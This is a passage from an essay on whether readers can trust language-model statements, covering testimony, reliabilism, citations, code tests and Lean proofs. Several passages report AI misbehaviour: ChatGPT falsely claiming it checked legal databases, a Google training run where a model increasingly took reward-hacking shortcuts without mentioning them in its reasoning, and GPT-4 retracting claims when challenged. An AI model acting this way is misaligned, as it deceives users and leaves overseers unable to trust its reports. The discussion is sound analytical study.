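Hattangadi and Schoubye consider language models' outputs meaningless, but agree that people can learn from them. In their example, someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader treats the reply as if a competent speaker had written it, assumes that "bat" means the animal because the other reading would be absurd, and learns something true. Hattangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning". Even if their account is right, a reader still needs to know whether the sentence, as the reader understands it, is true.

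Even if models' words do refer, their statements can be false. Luke's sentence could be false about Peano only if it was about him, and the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai are errors only if they are about Kalai. A lack of reference therefore can't be what makes these statements false. A full connection to the world doesn't prevent error either. Sita was wrong about the window even though she had working eyes, the right intention and a word with a long history.

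Reference also can't explain why a model gets Einstein's birthday right and Kalai's wrong. Both names are connected to a person through a chain of use, and the two cases differ only in the evidence about the person's birthday.

### Inherited corrections and live ones

Reynolds builds his account, published in August 2026, on this gap between meaning and accuracy. He asks whether an error in a statement can change what the system produces or accepts, and he doesn't dispute the arguments that models' words refer. The octopus and Izzy support opposite conclusions about reference, but both receive everything through a cable or a screen. Reynolds argues that information that doesn't come through that channel can't correct what does.

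Reynolds uses the term "derivative answerability" for what a model inherits from past corrections to its training text. The term applies only if those corrections were intended to make the text fit the facts. Propagandists also revise their texts, but to persuade an audience or keep to a party line, and a model trained on dense propaganda inherits the results of those revisions just as faithfully.

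He also expects general patterns to survive training better than particulars such as exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. This would explain the invented court cases that lawyers have cited in filings. A model trained on thousands of citations can learn their format without retaining the record each one refers to. Readers need these particulars to check a claim.

Live answerability requires a current way for new facts to affect the output. An automatic checker used in training provides this only until training ends. The benefit of its corrections can last, but a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't tell whether today's figure is right. A user's correction during a conversation is live, but it doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends with the conversation unless the system stores the correction and loads it again later.

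#### The same measurement from two sources

Reynolds illustrates the difference with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." In one case it comes from a calibrated assay, a laboratory test with logs, reference standards and later checks that can expose a mistake. In the other, a text-only model produces it because numbers like this are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases and is true under the same conditions.

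If the sample had contained 4.1 mg of lead, the assay would probably have given a different reading. The model would still have produced 3.2, because the amount of lead could not affect its output. If the sample does contain 3.2 mg, both statements are true, but the model's is true by luck.

#### Five features of corrective control

A system with a live route may still receive a new fact and do nothing with it. It also needs corrective control, the capacity to detect and repair a new error, which Reynolds divides into five features. The table adds an invented example of how a laboratory might lack each one.

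| Feature | What it requires | How a laboratory might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Target access | Changes in the facts reach the system | The report copies yesterday's figure |
| Detectability | The system can compare its output with a standard and register a mismatch | Nobody has a reference sample |
| Independence of the check | The check doesn't repeat the original error | Both tests use the same faulty reference sample |
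| Attribution | The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response | An alarm sounds but could refer to any of 50 samples |
| Effective uptake | The system can improve its output in time | Staff ignore every alarm |

Each of the five features comes in degrees, but a system needs at least a little of each, and they must work together along one path. An alarm on one machine doesn't help if the error is in another. Reynolds offers no formula for combining them into a score, because a gain in one feature may come with a loss in another.

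These features describe what a system can do, not how often it does it. An excellent system may rarely need to correct anything, while a poor one may make constant changes, some for the worse. A fair test therefore measures what fraction of its errors the system corrects and what fraction of its correct answers it makes wrong.

Independence matters especially when one model checks another. It should be measured by how often the checker makes the same mistake when the first model is wrong. Tan and colleagues found little such overlap between two models from different developers, but other pairs may share more errors.

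A coding agent from Anthropic works with a separate classifier, which examines each action the agent proposes and blocks those it judges destructive or irreversible. The classifier can therefore detect problems that the agent misses and act on them. Its developers later gave it more information about the agent's working environment, but nobody measured whether this made its errors more independent of the agent's. The classifier checks whether actions are safe, so its approval is not evidence that the agent's statements are true.

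#### Which additions should help

If the account is right, adding something to a model should help mainly with the tasks that lacked it. Reynolds makes these predictions:

| Addition | Where it should help | Where it should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Asking several times and comparing the answers | Reasoning that lacks consistency | Facts that all the answers get wrong |
| Searching records | Recent facts, quotations and references | Questions that need a new observation or experiment |
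| Tools and running code | Tasks where the model calls the right tool and uses the result | Tasks where the data are out of date or the tests check the wrong thing |
| Feedback from human judges | Conversational style, and facts the judges can check | Facts the judges can't check |
| Images or other sensor input | Recognising what is in view | Calibrated measurement |
| Expert review or practical results | Work with prompt and competent feedback | Work with rare or superficial review |

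Some existing evidence fits individual rows. Reynolds cites a 2021 study by Shuster and colleagues in which retrieving documents reduced hallucination in conversation, and a 2023 study in which models described objects that were not in the pictures they were given. Sampling the same model repeatedly is bad at exposing errors the model makes every time, as the first row predicts. But these results were available before Reynolds published his account, so it is unsurprising that his predictions agree with them.

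The more distinctive prediction is that each addition should help with one kind of task and do little for another. Reynolds proposes to test this with two sets of medical questions. The first is about recommendations that a model could find in guidelines or hospital records, and the second requires a current measurement or observation of a particular patient. Searching records should help mainly with the first set, and a measuring tool mainly with the questions in the second that depend on a measurement. If searching helped equally with both sets, that would count against the distinction between records and measurement.

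He has not yet run this test on real systems. He also concedes that a simpler theory predicts the same result, because records and measurements provide different information and a model does better when it has the information a question requires. The five features would improve on that theory only if they predicted how new combinations of tools and tasks turn out, with every classification fixed in advance. One proposed experiment would compare two equally accurate checking models that have the same information, only one of which was trained separately from the model they check. The separately trained checker should repair more errors if its mistakes overlap less with those of the model it checks. A theory that considers only the information supplied would predict no difference.

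## Whether a model's statement gives a reader reason to believe it

Reynolds's five features are useful to someone who can inspect a system and test how it handles errors, but a reader usually has only the model's statement. Suppose that a fictional botanist, Ruth Varga, was born on 7 March and that very few web pages mention her. A reader asks a model for her birthday, and it correctly answers, "Ruth Varga was born on 7 March." Whether the reader has any reason to believe this depends on what kind of source a model is and on how this one arrived at the date.

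### What kind of source is a model?

#### A speaker

People know most birthdays, including their own, because someone told them. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, gives the example of a student who tells him they come from Vermont. He believes it because he assumes that the student knows and is sincere.

A chatbot's answer can look exactly like testimony. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) imagines asking a friend, and then ChatGPT, who the 39th US president was. Both answer Jimmy Carter. The philosopher Christopher Green argues that a belief gained from a machine in this way is also testimonial, because it has the same content as one gained from a person, the listener forms it with the same abilities, and forming it feels the same.

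Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, finds that philosophers of testimony commonly require a person who testifies to intend to pass on the information, to be responsible for whether it is true, and to be someone a listener can trust as one person trusts another. Elizabeth Fricker therefore classes automated train announcements as fake testimony, although commuters learn from them when their trains leave.

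Jennifer Lackey gives a good reason to care less about the speaker's state of mind. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she describes a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because the curriculum requires it. Her pupils learn that humans evolved from earlier species, though she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that we learn from speakers' words and don't need them to believe what they say. As Iizuka explains, Lackey requires testimony to be reliable but doesn't require the speaker to know that it is true.

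Like Lackey's teacher, a model produces words without believing them, as far as anyone has shown. By Lackey's argument, that alone doesn't stop a reader from learning from the model, provided its words are reliable. The argument doesn't show that a model can testify, because Lackey reserves testimony for persons. Unlike a model, the teacher also decided to follow the curriculum, and parents could hold her responsible for getting it wrong.

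Another way to save the testimony view is to treat the people who wrote the training text as the witnesses. Freiman rejects this because those people never intended to testify through a chatbot, and because it draws attention away from the companies that built the chatbot. Varga's birthday raises a further difficulty, because if the model guessed the date, none of those people ever wrote it.

#### An instrument

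People learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it has no beliefs or intentions. According to the philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose account Iizuka summarises, a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable in the situation. The user also needs a non-arbitrary reason to assume this, such as having seen the instrument work many times or heard from others that it does. A large advantage of this view is that it replaces hard questions about minds with one that testing can answer.

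Freiman objects that philosophers designed such accounts for gauges. The petrol in a tank moves the needle, so we need only ask whether the gauge works and the driver reads it correctly. A chatbot's output is a sentence that depends on algorithms and on data from many people, and we also have to assess what the sentence claims.

A language model's errors also differ from an instrument's. Freiman and Boaz Miller point out that no instrument is perfectly accurate. Iizuka replies that we already allow for this. Someone who looks at a clock showing 1:55:06 believes only that it is about 1:55. A reader can't make the same allowance for a birthday given by a model, because a model that is guessing may be six months out, so "about 7 March" is hardly safer than "7 March". The reader needs to know how often the model guesses, which a margin of error doesn't show.

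Iizuka proposes classifying the belief by how the reader takes the output. A reader who accepts "7 March" at face value is treating the model as a witness, while one who takes it as a sign that 7 March is worth looking up is treating it as an instrument. This seems right, and it explains why the dispute is hard to settle by studying models alone, since one person may do both in the same conversation.

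Freiman proposes a separate category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs whose source is non-human but whose content is in ordinary language. This avoids both treating a chatbot as a person and ignoring the content of its sentences. But as Iizuka objects, Freiman doesn't say when a technology-based belief is justified, so a reader who accepts the category still doesn't know whether to believe a chatbot's statement.

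#### A producer of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the term to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that something has gone wrong only when the output is false, even though the same process produces true output.

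Magnus agrees, arguing that if a user adds "answer truthfully", those words are just more text for the model to continue. This is consistent with a model giving Einstein's real birthday and an invented one for Kalai in the same confident wording.

A source can be reliable without caring about truth, as a thermometer is. Indifference is a bad sign in a person because people who don't care whether something is true seldom check it. With a machine, we can examine how the output depends on the facts. Developers also reward correct answers in post-training, so training favors truth to some extent, at least on subjects where the graders know the facts.

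Magnus also argues that a chatbot has a model of discourse and no model of the world. He doesn't accept Othello-GPT, a network that developed an internal representation of the board, as a counterexample, because it had seen only Othello games, whereas a chatbot's suggested move might also depend on text about the history of the game or about Shakespeare's play. This is a good reason to expect lapses, but it doesn't show that every sentence a chatbot produces is unconnected to its subject.

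#### A partner in fiction

In *What is it like to be a bot?*, Lloyd suggests that GPT-4 improvises fiction with its users, and that we should read its output as we read the first line of a Kafka story. People are already good at this. They care what happens to Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, while knowing that he isn't real, and they can see a face in a drawing while knowing that it is only marks on paper. A user who read GPT-4's output this way could enjoy its fluency without being fooled by it.

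Magnus describes a related view, held by Fintan Mallory, that people who read a chatbot's output as meaningful assertion are engaged in make-believe. Mallory explicitly leaves open whether anyone should believe the output, but Lloyd thinks it would be foolish to regard any of it as fact.

One of Lloyd's own examples weakens the case for reading everything a model says as fiction. He writes that almost everything he "knows" about life in Regency country houses comes from Jane Austen. The quotation marks are fair if he has only the novels, but a historian who had compared the novels with letters and household accounts could claim to know some of what Austen describes. A model's answers can be checked in the same way, and a reader who treats them all as fiction ignores this evidence. Lloyd's advice was sensible for a new user in 2023, but it can't show that none of the model's statements deserved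 belief.

### Why the usual checks on a source work badly

Readers often decide whether to believe a stranger's claim without working out what kind of source it comes from. Magnus asks whether they can do the same with a chatbot. He believes an online shop when its website lists a product as out of stock, and he asks whether he should trust a chatbot even that much. He considers five methods people use to judge claims online and concludes that none of them works on a chatbot.

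People trust established authorities, but Magnus doesn't think a system with no concern for truth can be one. People also judge by style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually pick up the language of a subject while learning its content. Style isn't a reliable sign of knowledge in a model trained on text, since the model can acquire the language whether or not it gets the facts right.

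The plausibility of a claim is a better guide, but only for rejecting claims. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science named after three people. ChatGPT attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can tell from the name alone that two of the three are wrong. A reader can't reject "7 March" this way, because 8 March would sound just as plausible.

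A reader can also test a source on things the reader already knows, which Magnus calls calibration (not in the machine-learning sense). It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. ChatGPT, however, answered well about inductive risk, a widely discussed topic, and then often badly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a closely related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. With a language model, this may be less of a coincidence, because a reader's knowledge tends to end where a subject becomes obscure, and there is less training text about obscure subjects.

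The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. He is right about errors that a model makes every time, but too pessimistic about errors that vary between answers.

Magnus tried his examples on ChatGPT in 2023, and he doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can never deserve trust. His survey doesn't rule out that a large record of a model's answers on a particular subject could give a reason to trust it on that subject, though an individual reader seldom has such a record.

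### Reliability, and which record counts

The simplest condition for warrant is that the source is usually right. In Alvin Goldman's version, reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception and memory are standard examples of such processes. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) contrasts this view with accounts that require a person to have access to the reasons for a belief.

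To apply the condition to a model, we need a rate. Here are the results of an invented test:

| Subject | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| Birthdays | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 812 | 81% |

The overall figure of 81% is far below the model's accuracy on capitals and far above its accuracy on birthdays, and it depends on how many of each the test included. With 200 capitals and 800 birthdays, the same model would get 198 capitals and 80 birthdays right, for an overall accuracy of 28%.

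Magnus similarly objects to giving any single truth rate for chatbots, because the rate varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers may change the model between conversations. He therefore turns away from statistics, but the invented figures suggest using narrower statistics instead.

But it isn't obvious how narrow the class of questions should be. Suppose that 20 of the 200 birthdays belonged to famous people, and that the model got 18 of those right but only 2 of the other 180. Its accuracy is 90% for famous people and about 1% for obscure ones like Varga. We could narrow the class further to botanists, then to botanists with Hungarian surnames, and finally to Varga alone. The model has a perfect score in that last class, but this means only that its one answer is true.

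Philosophers call this the generality problem, and statisticians call it the reference class problem. No formula solves it, but a reader can reasonably use the narrowest class that they can recognise before they know the answer and for which there is a decent record. They could use "birthdays of people whom few web pages mention", but not "birthdays that the model happens to have learned", because they can't tell which those are.

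That second class still matters if we are judging the process. Perhaps Varga's birthday was one of the two right answers because the model had learned it from an obituary. The answer then came from a process that is usually right, but the reader can only place it among answers that are nearly always wrong. Reliabilists disagree about how to handle such evidence. Still, it seems odd to say the reader is entitled to believe the date when someone who knew how often such answers are wrong would bet heavily against it.

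Lloyd's "none" doesn't hold under this condition. His examples show that GPT-4 was unreliable at sorting words and at defending its answers when challenged, but that doesn't make it less accurate on the capitals of large countries.

#### What a careful reader can add

A reader doesn't have to believe everything a model outputs. Iizuka works out how much difference this makes. Let *a* be the probability that the model's answer is true, and *b* the probability that the reader judges correctly whether it is. The reader believes a true answer with probability *b* and a false one with probability 1 − *b*. The chance that an answer the reader believes is true is then

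*ab* / [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

A mediocre model and a good reader can together be quite reliable. If the model is right 60% of the time and the reader judges its statements correctly 90% of the time, then 93% of the statements the reader accepts are true (0.54/0.58).

The same formula shows why this doesn't help with Varga. A reader who has never heard of her can only guess at random, so *b* is 0.5. If *a* is 0.01, the result is 0.005/0.50, or 0.01, the same as *a*. Readers' own judgment helps most when they already know something about the subject. Iizuka warns that even then, nobody knows whether the skills people use to spot each other's falsehoods work on a machine, and that a reader who unconsciously treats a chatbot as a person may look for the wrong signs.

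### Safety and sensitivity

A process that is usually right can still be right by luck in a particular case. To rule out luck, some philosophers ask what would have happened if things had been slightly different. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. It is sensitive if the person would not have held it if it had been false. Robert Nozick made the sensitivity condition famous in 1981. Both conditions apply just as well to a model's answers.

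Suppose first that the model had learned nothing about Varga and drew 7 March from hundreds of dates with similar probabilities. The answer is true but unsafe, because another run would probably have produced a wrong date. It is also insensitive, because her real birthday did not affect the draw.

Now suppose that the training text included one accurate obituary, and that the model learned Varga's date of birth from it. The answer is safe if the newspaper was careful and the answer stays the same when the reader rephrases the question or asks again. It is also sensitive, because if Varga had been born on 8 March, the obituary would have given that date and training would have made the model more likely to output it. The connection through a newspaper and a training run is rather indirect, but most people's knowledge of Einstein's birthday is no more direct.

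A stable answer isn't necessarily safe. Some software always selects the most probable token, so if 7 March is even slightly more probable than 8 March, it will output 7 March every time. Varga's birthday could not easily have been different either, so it may seem that the answer could not easily have been false. To avoid this conclusion, we have to judge the method by its answers to similar questions, and it would give a wrong date for nearly all other obscure people. Someone then has to decide which questions are similar, so the reference-class problem returns.

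A statement can also be safe but insensitive. Suppose the model that learned from the obituary adds, "The newspaper did not misprint her birthday." This is safe if newspapers hardly ever misprint birthdays. But it is insensitive, because the model had no other source and would have output the same sentence if there had been a misprint. Critics of sensitivity use cases like this to argue that it is too strict a requirement for knowledge, since under it people could hardly ever know that a good source had not misled them.

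Epistemic security, as reconstructed from Lloyd, is closer to sensitivity, because both concern what would have happened if the statement had been false. It is more lenient in one way, because it also counts checks that someone makes after the model has answered.

GPT-4's answer that Paris is the capital of France meets both conditions, so it is a counterexample to the claim that none of a model's statements do. Rephrasing the question would not have changed the answer. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, millions of pages would have reflected the move, and GPT-4 would have answered Lyon.

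Lloyd could reply that the answer was less stable than it looks, because GPT-4 would take back almost any claim once a user questioned it. This serious fault would make a statement unsafe if GPT-4 made it after a misleading challenge, but it doesn't affect the first answer, which GPT-4 gave before anyone objected.

### Reasons the reader has and reasons the model writes

Many philosophers think that reliability, safety and sensitivity all leave something out. Someone who believes a true statement from a good source, but has no idea why the source is good, seems to be missing something.

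Hila argues that language models lack reflective justification. A builder can use Pythagoras's theorem for years without having seen a proof. The builder's trust is reasonable because other people worked through the proof, and schools and textbooks passed on the result. A mathematician who follows the proof also understands why the theorem is true. Hila, borrowing terms from Sosa, calls the ability to get things right reliably "animal knowledge" and says "reflective knowledge" also requires being able to assess the grounds for a belief.

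Hila argues that language models can reliably transmit information that people have already justified, but have no access to the reasons that justify it and can't evaluate evidence. On most subjects, most people also rely on information without knowing what justifies it, so this is no objection to using a model. Hila worries that people who get correct results without effort will stop examining reasons and evidence in their own fields, and reliable transmission depends on someone doing that work.

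The argument applies much better to theorems than to Varga's birthday, which can't be proved by reasoning alone. A record, such as an entry in a birth register, justifies the date. If the model learned the date from an obituary based on that record, it transmitted justified information without the justification. If it guessed, it had no justified information to transmit. Hila acknowledges that models hallucinate, so "reliably" has to be limited to subjects that the training text covers well.

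Lloyd's claim that none of GPT-4's output was epistemically secure depends on who must have the reasons for believing a statement. If the model must have them, and must be able to recognise its errors as errors, then on Hila's view the claim holds. But even a model that never made a mistake would fail this requirement, so the errors Lloyd collected would no longer matter to the argument.

If the reader must have the reasons, the answer depends on the reader. Someone who has checked 800 of a model's answers about capitals and found 792 right has a good reason to believe the next one. Someone who opened GPT-4 for the first time in September 2023 had much less evidence, and Lloyd's conclusion is roughly right for that person.

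#### Can written reasoning fill the gap?

A reader can treat a model's written reasoning, or the explanation it gives when asked, as an argument or as a report of what the model did. An argument is good if each step is correct and the conclusion follows, no matter how the model found it, which is why an automatic proof checker can ignore the proof's author. For Varga's birthday, the reader can use the explanation only as a report, because there are no steps to check. A report such as "This date comes from her obituary in a local newspaper" would be useful if it were accurate.

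A model's assurance that its statement is true may not give a reader reason to believe the statement. Magnus recounts the case of a lawyer who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the court decisions it had supplied were real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases. This was a second hallucination in support of the first, since ChatGPT had not checked the databases and had no means of doing so. A judge later fined the lawyer and a colleague for citing decisions that didn't exist.

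Google has measured a similar gap between what a model does and what its reasoning mentions. It measured this for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacks also acted on the written reasoning.

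*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses one run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. During that run, which applied such a penalty, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty probably caused the decline in mentions, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning.

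Anyone who judged that model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. Even at the start of the run, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. The experiment was small and didn't examine where models get their facts, so it gives no estimate of how often a stated source is the real one. It does show that training can make a model's written reasons diverge from its behaviour, and that a reader can't detect this from the text alone. A reader who is told about an obituary knows what to look for but still needs to find it.

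### Do models know anything?

Asking whether the model knows Varga's birthday may not give the reader a shortcut, because experts disagree about whether models know anything at all. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Language models know things now: yes | 11% | 34% |
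| Language models know things now: no | 54% | 31% |
| They could know things in theory: yes | 24% | 55% |
| They could know things in theory: no | 33% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. The philosophers' 54% is fewer than 30 people, and as a group the philosophers reported understanding language models less well than the computer scientists did. The answers about "now" also date from 2024. Still, only a third of the philosophers ruled out machine knowledge in principle.

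Part of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" means. The survey offered five definitions. The most popular among philosophers, accepted by 62%, was belief that results from intellectual virtue, which means roughly that the believer got it right by aiming at the truth. Only 47% accepted the traditional definition, justified true belief.

Whether a model knows something can depend on how knowledge is defined, as Fierro and colleagues show by questioning a small model, Llama 3 8B, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. If knowledge requires a consistent set of beliefs, the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals. But when asked to explain step by step, it gave a good account of why they count as mammals, so it did know this if a true belief and a sound justification are enough.

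Neither answer settles what a reader may believe. Lackey's teacher doesn't know that humans evolved, because she doesn't believe it, yet her pupils learn it from her. So people might still be able to learn from models even if every philosopher in the survey had answered no. A unanimous yes would be of little use to Varga's reader, who would still have to find out whether the model knew this date.

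### When plausibility takes the place of evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think that measuring how often models are right misses the main danger. They call it "Epistemia", a condition in which the plausibility of a text replaces the evaluation of evidence, so that people feel they know something without having judged the evidence themselves. Search engines left users to compare a list of documents, whereas a chatbot gives them one finished answer. The problem persists even when every answer is accurate, they argue, and better models make it worse because their answers are more persuasive.

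They base this on seven differences between people and language models. People start from perception, interpret whole situations, and draw on experience, motives and causal understanding. People monitor their own uncertainty and stake something on their judgements. On this account, models only continue text.

The part of the thesis about readers has good support. People treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy, and in ordinary life this often works. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock trial in which jurors found more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. In another study, participants began to discount an overconfident witness only after they had seen the witness make mistakes. Chatbot users seldom find out that an obscure fact, such as a date, was wrong. Someone who believes that Varga was born on 7 March because the sentence sounds confident has a true belief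 but no good reason for it, even if the model learned the date from a reliable obituary.

Their claims about models are much too strong. They write that language models lack metacognition entirely, that a model must always produce an answer, and that phrases such as "I'm not sure" never reflect an internal signal. But probes can often detect from a model's hidden states that its answer is wrong, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed on AA-Omniscience. Models do have internal signals of uncertainty, but they use them badly, some much worse than others.

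Reliabilists would also reject the claim that accuracy makes no difference. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) hold that an AI system's outputs can be justified without any understanding or intention on its part, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. They were not writing about Epistemia, and they work for Google, which sells such systems. They share some of the concern, warning that people may lose skills by relying on AI. They propose basing trust on demonstrated competence, on whether claims are open to refutation, and on behaviour that would count as intellectually virtuous in a person, all of which outsiders could in principle test.

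Encyclopaedias also give finished answers, and hardly anyone who looks up a capital city weighs the evidence for it. Magnus recalls that Wikipedia caused similar alarm some twenty years ago. People largely got over it, partly by lowering their standards and partly because Wikipedia changed its policies in ways that made misinformation harder to introduce. Wikipedia's readers can rely on other people's evaluation, just as Hila's builder relies on mathematicians.

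Two people can therefore read the same correct answer about a capital, and only one of them may have good reason to believe it. One accepts the answer because it sounds right, while the other has seen the model's record on several hundred such questions. "Epistemia" fairly describes the first reader but not the second, who has done some evaluation of the source, though not of the claim. The second reader still has weaker grounds for belief than someone with a good encyclopaedia. A printed page stays the same after someone checks it, but a developer may replace the model behind a chatbot without users noticing, so a record compiled in March may describe a model no longer in use by June.

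## What search, tests and proof checkers add

Without an up-to-date record of a model's accuracy, a reader can still check a particular answer against something outside the model, such as a document, a running program or a proof checker. How much this helps depends on which two things the check compares.

### Following a citation

Suppose the reader asks for Ruth Varga's birthday again, this time using a chatbot that can search the web. The model writes a query, perhaps "Ruth Varga botanist born". A search engine returns a list of pages, and the software adds passages from some of them to the model's input. If a passage from an obituary gives her birthday as 7 March, the model will very likely output that date with a link to the obituary.

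Search can supply facts that the training text lacked, including newer ones. But the model still writes the sentence and chooses the source to cite for it, and it can get either wrong.

A model that answers from its weights sometimes cites a source that doesn't exist, combining a newspaper's name, a plausible headline and a date, much as ChatGPT invented court decisions. Reynolds notes that a citation generated from the weights may still be right, but the way the model produced it gives little reason to think so. A reader can catch this error by looking up the source in a library catalogue, a court database or the newspaper's archive. The error should be rare if the software copies its links directly from the search results.

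A real source may also fail to support the claim. The obituary might give 7 March as the day Varga died, or it might be for another Ruth Varga. In law, a model might cite a real decision for a rule that appears only in the dissent. Checking that the case exists would not reveal the error. Someone has to compare the passage with the claim, including any qualifications, because "probably born in early March" doesn't support "born on 7 March".

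Finally, the source may support the claim but be wrong. The newspaper may have misprinted the date, or a model may accurately report a medical guideline that its publisher has since withdrawn. The reader then needs a second source that got the fact independently, such as the birth register, because reading the first more carefully won't reveal the error. Websites that copied the obituary add no evidence, and neither does a page that another model wrote by guessing.

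The error rate measured for cited answers depends heavily on how thoroughly someone checks them. Suppose that of 1,000 such answers, 20 cite a source that doesn't exist, 98 cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, and 44 accurately repeat a source's mistake. Someone who only checks that the sources exist will find an error rate of 2%. Someone who also reads the cited passages will find 11.8%, and someone who also checks the facts will find 16.2%. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checks produced it.

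If a reader opens the birth register and finds the date the model gave, 7 March, the model's statement is epistemically secure, whether the model learned the date or guessed it. A link the reader doesn't open provides much less security. It makes the answer easier to check, but can also make an unchecked answer look checked.

### Running the code

When a model writes a program, a computer can run it and check whether it does what it should. Suppose a model writes a program to sort the words of a sentence by length, the task GPT-4 failed in Lloyd's conversation. The test runs the program on Lloyd's sentence in lower case, "please sort this sentence by word length", and checks that no word in the output is shorter than the word before it.

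The model first uses the Python command `sorted(words)`, which sorts alphabetically and outputs "by length please sentence sort this word". The test fails at "sort", which has four letters and follows a word with eight. This failure is added to the model's input and shows what is wrong, so the model changes the command to `sorted(set(words), key=len)`. The program now sorts by length and passes the test.

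The program also has a new fault, because `set` discards repeated words. Given "the cat saw the dog", it returns four words instead of five. The test misses this because Lloyd's sentence has no repeated words. The rule is also too weak, since it concerns only the order of the output. A program that returned nothing would pass. One of GPT-4's answers to Lloyd, "by sort this Please length sentence", would also pass, because it is in the right order even though it lacks "word". A better test would require every word to appear as often in the output as in the input, and would include sentences with repeated words.

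A property is a rule that a piece of code should satisfy, and software can check it on many automatically generated inputs. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers such properties and tests them this way. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most widely used Python packages. The researchers validated the results extensively by hand before reporting them to the developers. This was sensible because an agent can infer a property that the code was never supposed to have.

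Testing a program on more inputs helps, but tests seldom cover every possible input. A single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible values, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second for a year would get through less than 0.2%. If the program fails on only one value, testing will probably never find it.

A test can also contain the same mistake as the program. If a model misreads "word length" as the number of syllables and writes both the program and the test, the program will pass and still be wrong. A pass is stronger evidence if a person writes the test separately, or at least reads it. Otherwise, it shows only that the program did what the test required on the inputs tried, which may be enough for simple software.

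### How Lean checks a proof

The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. A test could confirm this for the first million values of n, but a proof covers all of them. Write S(n) for the sum. The claim is then

2 × S(n) = n(n + 1)

For n = 0, both sides are 0. Now suppose the claim holds for some n. The next sum is S(n + 1) = S(n) + (n + 1), so

2 × S(n + 1) = n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)

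which is the claim for n + 1. It therefore holds for 1, then for 2, and so on without end.

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write such proofs for a computer to check. The author writes the claim in Lean's formal language, followed by instructions for proving it. Lean expands the instructions into a complete proof, and a comparatively small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from a rule of logic, a definition, an axiom or a theorem that Lean has already checked. If the author had written (n + 1)(n + 3) at the end of the last line, no rule would justify it, and the kernel would reject the proof.

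The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. A model can submit a thousand wrong proofs before a right one, and those failures are no reason to doubt the one that passes. This matters most when a proof is too long for anyone to read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked for 11 days, largely autonomously, to produce the first complete computer-checked proof, which contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

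Readers no longer have to trust the model, but they do have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement.

In Lean, an axiom is a proposition that the kernel accepts without proof, as the Ethereum Foundation explains in a review of Lean proofs about a software system. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms. Anyone can add more, so an author could add Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it immediately. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

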